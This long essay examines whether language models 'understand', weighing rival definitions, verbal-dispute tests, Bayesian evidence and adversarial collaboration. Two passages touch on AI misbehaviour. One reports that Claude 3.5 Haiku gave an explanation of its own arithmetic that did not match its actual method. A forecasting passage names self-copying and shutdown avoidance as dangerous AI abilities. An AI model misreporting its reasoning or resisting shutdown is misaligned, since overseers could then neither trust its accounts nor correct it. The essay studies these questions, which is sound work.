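According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, a 2023 forum post, Hofstadter had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014, four years before the *Atlantic* essay. Those worries are compatible with the essay, because a person can fear where a technology is going and still find its current products shallow. But his views probably changed more gradually than his public statements suggest.

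People can be criticized for taking either side. Salvaggio complained that anyone who uses the parrot metaphor gets "a hundred AI bros" explaining that they are wrong. When he stepped back from it, Bender told him that hostility to the phrase was not unrelated to misogyny, and asked him to examine the privilege that let him walk away. He agreed with her about the misogyny, but after the exchange he was unsure where they disagreed. Others who watched it may have kept their doubts to themselves. Some participants also have a professional stake. Bubeck works for a company that sells language models, and Bender co-wrote a book called *The AI Con*.

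The 2022 survey suggests how much loud voices can distort impressions of what a field believes. Michael and colleagues also asked whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did. On text-only understanding, their guess was off by just two points. So insiders can badly misjudge what their colleagues think, and they cannot easily tell on which questions. Asking the same 327 people again about the statement on text-only understanding would reveal more about who has changed their mind than any collection of public conversions.

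## What "understanding" means, and which disagreements are about the word

Two people who watch a chatbot answer a question may disagree about whether it understood because they disagree about what it can do, or only because they mean different things by "understand". Millière and Buckner add that researchers bring assumptions about minds and meaning to the dispute, often without stating them, and that these determine which evidence they treat as relevant.

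### Five things people mean by the word

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out what the speaker wanted to convey. Bender still holds this view. In an interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she said that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, which gives language models access to "a shadow" of the words' conventional meanings, but no more than that.

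Other people use "understanding" to mean an ability. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities that show mastery of the reasons for it. For example, someone who understands a proof can explain it, apply its idea elsewhere and say what would follow if a condition changed. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework of this kind, in which the standard for understanding depends on the questions, answers and explanations one chooses.

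Many people think that whether a system understands depends partly on how it arrives at its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave an example that explains why. He imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a huge table of all possible exchanges. Few people would say that this machine understood anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such machines, because they write text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

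Mitchell and Krakauer do care. They say that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, but they connect it with concepts, by which they mean internal models of things, events and oneself that include knowledge of what causes what. Such models let people predict from little data and work out what would have happened otherwise. This notion can come apart from ability even in people. Critics of quantum mechanics have long complained that it lets physicists calculate correctly without giving them a conceptual understanding of what they are calculating. (The levels of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz find in circuits are a more detailed version of the same notion.)

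Another notion of understanding involves conscious experience. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that people know what "tickle" means because they have bodies and have felt one, while a language model can only connect the word with other words. Searle, who devised the Chinese room, later argued that a mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

Finally, some philosophers see understanding as part of a social practice. Robert Brandom holds that people who make a claim commit themselves to it and may have to defend it with reasons. He contrasts them with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it does not know what follows from its report and has not committed itself to anything.

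### Three cases

These notions give different verdicts on three cases:

- An unreleased OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026.
- A student has memorised a correct proof and recites it in an oral exam without following it.
- Bender and Koller's octopus answers messages about islands it has never seen.

| What understanding requires | The model | The student | The octopus |
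|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what somebody meant | Yes, if delivering the requested proof is enough | No | No |
| Explaining, applying and inferring | Yes for inferring, less clearly for explaining | No | No, as the bear shows |
| The right internal model | Unknown | No | Incomplete at best |
| Conscious experience of the meaning | Unknown, and many doubt it | No | No |
| Being answerable for what one says | No | Partly | No |

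The student is the easiest case. She meets none of the standards except perhaps the last, since the examiner can ask her to justify a step and fail her when she can't. The octopus does hardly better. Bender and Koller gave it feelings, since it cuts the cable out of loneliness, but it has no experience of what "coconut" refers to.

The verdicts differ most on the model, even though people can agree about the main facts: the proof is valid, nobody had published one before, and OpenAI, not the model, had to withdraw or repair the October papers that contained errors. Someone who thinks of understanding as ability will probably say that the model understands the conjecture, and someone who thinks of it as answerability will say that it does not, but neither has overlooked a fact about the model.

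The question about the network's internal model is a factual one. Two people who share Mitchell and Krakauer's notion of understanding could still disagree about the answer, because nobody has traced how the network found this proof.

In people, these features usually occur together. Queloz and Beckmann note that someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict it and diagnose what has gone wrong with it, so a single word works well enough. It works less well for systems in which having one of these abilities is weak evidence of having the others.

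### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about a word. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who argue about this agree on every movement the man and the squirrel make.

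A dispute is verbal, in Chalmers's sense, if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were originally arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something else. If there is none, it is probably verbal.

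For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered terms. For example, "understanding₁" could mean being able to solve new problems in a field, and "understanding₂" could mean working out what people intend and being accountable for one's reply. Two researchers may agree that a model has the first and lacks the second. If they still disagree about which one to call "understanding", their disagreement is only about the word.

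Bender and her opponents disagree about more than the word "understand". In the lecture that The Student Life reported, she compared using a language model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her opponents would reject that comparison even though it doesn't contain the word. A critic who accepts that the models are often reliable could have a purely verbal dispute with the same opponents. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, not just on the sentence they are arguing about.

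The test has an exception. Some words express concepts so basic that people cannot state a real disagreement once those words are banned. "Conscious" may be one of them. If two people disagree about whether a model feels anything, banning "feel", "experience" and "conscious" may leave them unable to state their disagreement even though they have not settled it.

### The six claims, sorted

The same test can sort the six claims in the dispute.

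| Claim | What people can still disagree about | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Surface claim | Whether statistics about word forms can account for a given output | Empirical |
| World-model claim | Whether a network represents a given situation and uses the representation | Empirical |
| Reasoning claim | Whether models can solve problems unlike those in their training data | Empirical |
| Meaning claim | How much a learner can work out from text about things outside it | Mixed |
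| Reader claim | How much people read into a text, and what the output achieves without them | Mixed |
| Social claim | Mainly who should answer for the text | Mostly definitional |

Empirical claims can turn into definitional ones. For example, if someone defines "reasoning" as something people do and machines don't, no proof a machine writes will count as reasoning.

The claim about meaning is the most complicated. Piantadosi and Hill agree with Bender and Koller about what the octopus lacks, but they disagree about whether to call what it has an incomplete meaning or a reflection of meaning. That disagreement is mostly about the word "meaning". But the two sides also expected different things of real models, and Bender and Koller's failed prediction about adding three and five, for example, was about facts rather than the word.

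### What the social claim can and cannot show

The social claim concerns intentions and accountability. Whether a program has intentions is partly an empirical question, because researchers can look inside a network for states that work like intentions. Accountability does not depend on what is inside the network, so both sides can agree that a court cannot punish a language model, that the model does not lose its reputation when it is wrong, and that a company or a user may have to pay for the damage.

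The usual reply is that this claim concerns status, not ability. A judge who retires can no longer pass sentence but knows as much law as before. Similarly, a model's proofs may be valid and its diagnoses correct even though nobody can hold it to its word.

The reply is right about proofs and diagnoses, but some uses of language depend on the status. An actor who says "I promise" on stage has not made a promise, however well he speaks the line. A chatbot's "I promise to call you tomorrow" is not a promise either, unless somebody takes responsibility for keeping it. Testimony, consent and apologies also depend on the status. The social claim therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a program can apologise, but no reason to doubt that it can prove a theorem.

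A related question, whether the reasons a model gives are its actual reasons, is empirical. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, its explanation did not match the method it had used, although people often misreport their reasons too.

### What follows if readers supply the sense

The reader claim is that people supply the meaning when they read a model's output. The modest version of this claim has good support. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a chatbot called Eliza, and Mitchell and Krakauer note that people came to believe it understood them even though it was simple. The tendency to see understanding behind even the slightest sign of humanlike language is now called the Eliza effect.

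The Eliza effect shows that a reader's impression of being understood is poor evidence of understanding, but it does not show that the impression is always wrong. The claim about readers concerns a language model's audience, so finding out whether the model has an ability requires examining the model itself.

Readers also have to interpret what other people write. Bender told WHYY that text messages require more guesswork than face-to-face conversation, where people share a setting and can hear tone of voice. In her view, text messages differ from a language model's output because somebody meant something by them. The strong version of the reader claim therefore depends on the claim about intentions, and code that runs without a reader still counts against it.

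The modest version matters in practice even if models are very capable. Bender objects to chatbots that call themselves "I" because she thinks this design choice makes it harder to see what the system can do. She also worries that people pass on what a chatbot told them without naming the source. A system that is right 95% of the time can cause these problems more easily than an obviously unreliable one, because people stop checking its answers.

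### The argument about wording

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026), Bender and Inie propose replacements for words that make software sound human. They sort these words into categories that include thinking, emotion, communication, agency and human roles.

| Common wording | Their replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
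| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

Their case is strongest for agency, because "The students used ChatGPT" makes clear who did what, which the original wording hides. Keller and Eisenmann reject many objections to humanlike descriptions, but they think researchers should choose their language carefully. They mention an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing such descriptions out of publications.

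Other replacement terms lose information or imply an answer to a disputed question. "Undesirable output" covers both a rude reply and an invented court case, but only the second is a false statement of fact. "Conversation simulator" implies that the conversation isn't real, which is disputed.

Bender and Inie justify dropping the word "hallucination" partly by saying that desirable and undesirable outputs do not differ fundamentally on the system's side. Some evidence counts against this empirical claim. Saynova and colleagues found that recalled facts and guesses depend on different parts of a network. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of a small Llama 3 model. The classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. This shows that a network's activations can differ between true and false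 statements, but not that a model registers its own errors, because the statements were clear-cut and the model was reading them rather than writing them.

Language that plays down what these systems can do can also mislead people. The Argument claims that one critic left the public "wildly less equipped to understand what's happening in AI right now" by describing language models as mere text predictors. A reader who thinks of every system as autocomplete will be badly prepared for one that can break into a computer network.

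### Whether a definition can be better than another

Gallie's lecture *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) began with the sentence "This picture is painted in oils". Somebody may object that the painter used tempera, but both sides know what would settle the matter. If they disagree about "This picture is a work of art", they may not know what would settle it. Gallie called concepts like "work of art", which invite endless argument, essentially contested. Such a concept expresses approval and has several components, and people who trace their use of it to the same model examples give those components different weights.

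Professionalism in medicine is a recent example. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes two camps that both claim the physician William Osler as their intellectual ancestor. They argue over how to weigh doctors' autonomy against their accountability. Bowker holds that neither camp is empirically wrong, because ranking these goods is a moral judgement.

"Understanding" fits this description of a contested concept fairly well. The word expresses approval, it covers several abilities, and everybody starts from the example of a competent person. But calling a concept contested can become an excuse for not testing claims that can be tested. If one person says that a model's diagnoses are random and another says they are reliable, they should test the diagnoses.

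People can still give reasons for preferring one definition, even where no fact settles the choice. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett, 2013) discusses an old example where a missionary meets a community that applies its word for "good" to people and actions quite different from those the missionary calls good. The two sides use the word by different standards, yet most people feel that the two sides disagree. One explanation is that calling something good recommends it, so the missionary and the community are arguing about how to live. Chalmers makes a related point about "torture" and "terrorism". What counts as torture may be a verbal question, but the answer affects how people treat the act.

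Queloz and Beckmann argue that "understanding" matters in this way because it guides trust. They imagine a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and tries to decide whether to believe it without asking what the model understands. She might begin with its test scores, but these can hide important differences. Suppose 90% of the cases in a test are common and 10% are unusual:

| | Common cases right | Unusual cases right | Total score |
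|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If her patient has an unusual illness, she should trust B much more than A. She can't rely on how each model did on similar patients, because she can't tell which patients are similar without knowing what is wrong with this one, which is what she asked the models. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer: whether the answer depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded, and whether it fits the model's answers about treatment. Queloz and Beckmann recognise these as the questions philosophers ask about understanding, and conclude that the doctor has reintroduced the concept under another name.

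They take this to show that the debate is not merely verbal. It does show that the doctor's questions matter, but she asked them without using the word "understanding", as Chalmers recommends. He advises people to stop asking what X really is, decide what they want X to do, and find out what can do it.

On that approach, the best definition depends on the purpose. The doctor needs to know about the machine's abilities and what produces them, the hospital's lawyers need to know who is responsible for a mistake, and anyone worried about mistreating a machine needs to know whether it has experiences. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) says that whether chatbots understand depends on the criteria, and that they may do so "in their own ways". Mitchell and Krakauer also raise the possibility of new, nonhuman modes of understanding. These suggestions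 are useful only if somebody specifies which abilities such a mode includes.

People go wrong when they reach a verdict about understanding for one purpose and use it for another. Success at proving theorems doesn't show that a model can safely look after elderly patients unsupervised, and a model that can't be held legally responsible may still read X-rays accurately.

### Charges of moving the standard

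Each side accuses the other of changing what "understanding" means. One charge is that sceptics used to describe what machines could not do, and now prescribe what may count as understanding. A prediction by René Descartes shows how such a change could happen. In 1637 he wrote that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever somebody says to it, as even the dullest people can. Taken as a forecast about conversation, this was wrong. Somebody could save it by saying that a machine's answers are never meaningful, whatever they are like, but that would turn the forecast into a rule about the word "meaningful".

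The charge against Bender is partly fair. Her 2020 paper with Koller contained both a definition and predictions, and after the prediction about addition failed, her argument had to rely more on the definition. The 2026 list of replacement words is openly prescriptive. But she did not invent the definition to escape the evidence, because she had it before the prediction failed. Her remark about the Magic 8 Ball also shows that she still makes descriptive claims.

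The opposite charge is that enthusiasts have lowered the standard until machines could meet it. Bender told WHYY that it devalues what it means to be human to reduce human activity to "just its observable form" to claim that a language model is as good as a person. She said people also reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

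This charge has some support too. One popular set of tests was called General Language Understanding Evaluation. Mitchell and Krakauer observe that such names reflect an assumption that a high score requires humanlike understanding, even though models could earn points through shortcuts. Later claims were often modest. Andrew Ng, for example, said that language models understand the world "to some extent", which is an easier standard to meet than the older one of understanding as people do.

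The tests, however, have become much harder. In 2019 models were choosing between two ready-made sentences, and by late 2026 they were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Citing those proofs as evidence of ability does not lower the standard for ability. Nor does it devalue people, unless one also claims that ability is all there is to being human. Sam Altman came close to saying that when he tweeted that he and his readers are stochastic parrots, and Bender's objection is a good answer to him.

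## How evidence can settle a question whose terms are disputed

Two people can start with the same opinion, accept the same experimental result, reason correctly and still reach different conclusions, because they already disagreed about what the experiment could show. So someone who keeps their old opinion after reading about a striking experiment may not be stubborn, though opponents often suspect it.

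### One result, two conclusions

Suppose Ines and Paul both give a probability of 50% to the claim that language models lack world models. Then they read about Othello-GPT, the small network whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited its internal record of the board. (All the probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.)

Ines thinks this result had a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability for the claim C, given the result E, is

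P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

= (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Paul takes the claim to be about models of ordinary text. Because a list of moves determines the board position exactly, he thinks a network for a board game would probably keep track of the board whether or not chatbots have world models. He gives the result a probability of 0.8 in both cases, so his confidence in the claim stays at 50%.

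Both have the arithmetic right. They disagree about how much we can learn about chatbots from a board game, and they can argue about that directly.

The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor, determines how much each person updates. It is 8 for Ines and 1 for Paul. Rosa's is also 8, but she was already 95% sure of the claim. The table shows the effect of further independent results that each person considers as informative as the first.

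| | At the start | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 11% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Rosa | 95% | 70% | 23% | 3.6% |
| Paul | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rosa and Ines start with very different estimates and come to agree. Paul starts with the same estimate as Ines, but more evidence of this kind widens the gap between them. To lower Paul's estimate, researchers need a result that he would expect mainly if the claim were false. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its Texas features might qualify, because Haiku is an ordinary language model. If he gave that result a probability of 0.2 assuming the claim is true and 0.6 assuming it is false, his estimate would fall from 50% to 25%.

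There are other reasonable grounds for a ratio close to 1. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of a person's visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Someone with this in mind may learn little from an accurate probe and much more from an edit that changes the output.

If somebody defines a world model as something only a creature with a body can have, a chatbot lacks one however its network works. Since this claim, C, holds in every possible case, assuming it doesn't help predict how an experiment will turn out. In notation, P(E | C) = P(E) for every result E, so Bayes' theorem reduces to P(C | E) = P(C). No success or failure can change the claim's probability, so a person who relies on the definition can't cite a chatbot's blunders as support.

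### Saving a claim by changing an assumption

A general claim seldom leads to a prediction by itself. "Language models do not understand" implies nothing about translation unless one adds that accurate translation requires understanding. Philosophers of science call such an addition an auxiliary assumption. If a model translates accurately, at least one of the two statements is false, but logic alone can't show which one. Bender and Koller were ready to give up the auxiliary assumption when they wrote that accurate translation might not require understanding.

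Adding an assumption to reconcile a theory with conflicting evidence can be reasonable. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated it should be. They tried the same thing when Mercury strayed, but the planet they assumed, Vulcan, does not exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

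The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded from such cases that a change of assumptions is progress if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. Bender and Koller's reply does not yet meet this standard. If accurate translation doesn't require understanding, they would have to name a task that does, and models would have to fail it.

Defenders of language models change their assumptions too. When the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on long puzzles, one reply was that the models had wrongly estimated how much text they could produce. Researchers could test this explanation, and it accounted for only part of the failure.

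### Disagreement over whether the test was any good

The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. One of them, Joseph Weber, reported waves, while others built detectors and found none. To judge which detectors were good, the physicists had to know whether there were waves strong enough to register, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this loop the experimenter's regress.

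The argument over the Tower of Hanoi was circular in the same way. Someone who believes that models reason can say that writing out hundreds of moves tested stamina, while writing a short program to print them tested reasoning. Someone who doesn't believe this can say that the long list showed that the models couldn't reason, and that the models had memorised the program. Each can treat the test that gave the result they expected as the valid one.

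People can sometimes avoid this circularity by looking for faults in a test that anyone can confirm without first deciding whether models reason. For example, River Crossing with six pairs has no solution, so a model's failure to solve it is not evidence that the model can't reason. People can also try the test on systems that both sides already agree about. The untrained version of Othello-GPT served this purpose for the probes, because everyone accepts that it has no internal representation of the board. A program that only counts word sequences should fail a reasoning test, and careful people with pencil and paper should pass it.

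Collins knew that this kind of calibration has limits. Physicists could put a pulse of known energy into a detector, but the pulse may differ from a gravitational wave in some way that matters. Similarly, a test that a word-counting program fails may still contain a shortcut that only a large network can find.

### Moving a goalpost and correcting a test

People who change the standard after a result may be repairing a faulty test or protecting their opinion. Niven and Kao repaired a test of argument comprehension by adding mirrored questions, which cancelled out the wording cues that BERT had used. Anyone could check the fault, and a system that could follow arguments would still have passed the repaired test.

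The dispute over Bender and Koller's example of adding three and five went differently. After GPT-3 got the sum right, a sceptic could fairly have objected that it had probably memorised the answer. The sceptic could then have chosen sums too long to appear in any training text and said how many a model had to get right. Bender instead holds that the argument never depended on the examples. That may describe the argument accurately, but it withdraws a test that a model could pass and does not replace it.

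Enthusiasts can make a test easier after the fact. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so anyone who compared that score with earlier models' results on the standard setup would be doing this.

When someone objects to a test result, it helps to ask whether they would have raised the same objection to the opposite result. If exam questions are too artificial to count as evidence when a model does well, they are too artificial when it does badly.

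### A horse that seemed to calculate

Animal researchers faced these problems much earlier. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, but this left open whether Hans could calculate.

Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to. He also kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Hans did well only when the questioner knew the answer and was in view. Without noticing, people tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans took this as his cue to stop. Pfungst later played the horse's part and found that he could tap out other people's answers in the same way.

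Hans's public performances could not settle whether he could calculate, because a horse that calculates and a horse that watches people would both have given right answers. In terms of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Using a questioner who did not know the answer separated the two explanations, without requiring anyone to agree on a definition of arithmetic. Niven and Kao used the same approach when they withheld the arguments from BERT. The investigation of Hans also revealed a real skill that nobody had been looking for, which was reading tiny movements.

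In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that people should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and repeat it until it became a habit. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

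Many sceptics about language models argue in the spirit of Morgan's canon. The canon is a sensible default when an ordinary explanation has not been ruled out, but it isn't evidence, and it requires an agreed ranking of abilities from lower to higher. That ranking is doubtful for neural networks. In the network that learned modular addition, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers and left the general method. Memorising seems the lower ability, but the general method was the more economical explanation for that network. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher ability if there is independent evidence of it, and experiments on a network's activations can provide such evidence.

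### Rival theories of consciousness

Consciousness research is a closer comparison, because scientists in the field can't agree on what consciousness is and have more than 20 theories of it. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that, in a survey of over 400 experiments, it was largely possible to tell from the design alone which theory the results would support.

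To break this pattern, the Cogitate Consortium compared two theories of consciousness through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain is crucial for this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and in people it probably arises mainly at the back of the brain.

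Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the design, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

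| | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back, and adding the front doesn't help | Also at the front | The kind of image in both places, but its orientation reliably only at the back. Adding the front didn't help |
| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the image | At the front, a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back. At the front, a burst only when the image appeared |
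| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and areas for faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither. A further measure found brief links to the front |

The most serious failure for the workspace theory was the missing second burst. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain recorded the predicted pair of bursts, although the same analysis found that pattern in visual areas. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain.

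Both camps still sounded content when the consortium first presented the results in 2023. Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, said that they confirmed its claim about the back of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of the workspace theory, stressed the burst that did occur. Each also offered an auxiliary assumption to explain the failures. Boly suggested that the recordings had sampled too few places, and she had a point, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for her side's prediction about synchrony. Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered by the time the image disappeared. His explanation would need its own test, such as asking people whether they noticed the image vanish.

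The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 outside experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental ideas. Ferrante and colleagues concede that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could keep that core while changing their minds about which part of the brain implements it.

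The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration" and advised the project, had warned its leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When the data go against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they think of ways to explain the result.

Kahneman's warning may be a little too pessimistic. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they had changed their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. All of them came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, so the figures probably overstate how often participants change their views. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that *other* people change their minds.

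### A procedure for disputes about AI

The same approach could work for many of the claims about language models:

1. Split the disputed claim into smaller ones that both sides can state without the word "understand", and set aside any that no result could affect.
2. Let both sides design the test, including trial runs on systems they already agree about.
3. Write down the prompts, the pass mark and what each outcome would mean.
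4. Have each side record how probable it considers each outcome.
5. Let neutral people run the test.

One testable claim is that a language model continues a story without using any representation of where the characters are. Researchers could write new stories, find the part of the network that seems to represent a character's location, change the represented location from the kitchen to the garden, and ask the model what the character can see. The two sides might agree that the model passes if at least 80% of its answers then fit the garden and random changes of the same size rarely have this effect.

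Either result of a test can inform an onlooker, even if neither side concedes. Suppose the sceptic gives the model a 10% chance of passing and the opponent gives it 70%. If the model passes, an onlooker who started out thinking the two accounts equally likely should give the opponent's a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. If it fails, the onlooker should give the sceptic's account a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

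Consciousness researchers have begun to work like this. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a scheme in which the leaders of rival theories register their predictions and an analysis then compares the theories by probability. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which uses monkeys and mice to follow up the Cogitate study, sets a Bayes factor of 10 as the threshold before data collection. The ratio of 7 in the story example is below that threshold, so the two sides would need a further test.

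Language models also let a researcher quietly try many prompts until one gives the desired answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests fixing the prompts and the analysis now and running the study on a model released later. This works because a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails to do so with another. However, the researchers would have to keep the test questions secret, or the new model might have trained on them.

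### Where people have tried it

Parts of the procedure are already in use in disputes about AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks, a panel of judges and a threshold for a bet. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus's side of the bet reveals much less about his view, because it makes sense for anyone who puts the chance below that. The result will show whether AI systems can do enough of the tasks, but not how they do them.

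A fuller attempt concerned the danger from AI rather than its understanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement.

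They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The questions that mattered most to one group were mostly not the ones that mattered to the other, as with Ines and Paul. A dispute about what current models can do should be easier to settle than one about the year 2100, because the results arrive sooner. But the two sides of the dispute over understanding have so far mostly debated and answered each other's papers, and do not seem to have designed a major experiment together.

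### What the procedure cannot do

A test that everyone accepts may miss what matters most to each side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this difficulty in another collaboration on consciousness. Supporters of some theories had to add auxiliary assumptions to take part in a shared experiment, and then had little confidence in their own predictions. Compromise could also push a test towards side issues. In AI, a sceptic whose main concern is accountability might agree to an experiment about story characters, but its result would not address that concern.

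The procedure is also slow. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects take years and a lot of money but cover only a few theories at a time. The Cogitate study took seven years from first plans to publication in *Nature*. Language models can go from failing a test to doing well on it within months, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. Researchers would therefore have to keep tests of language models small and repeat them on each new generation.

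Experiments also cannot settle which definition to use. If the sceptic and the opponent agree on every result and still disagree about whether to call it understanding, they need a different kind of discussion. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for opponents to work on theoretical disputes together. The sceptic and the opponent could at least publish a joint list of the facts they agree on and the purposes for which each prefers a particular definition, so that readers would not mistake the remaining disagreement for one about what the models can do.
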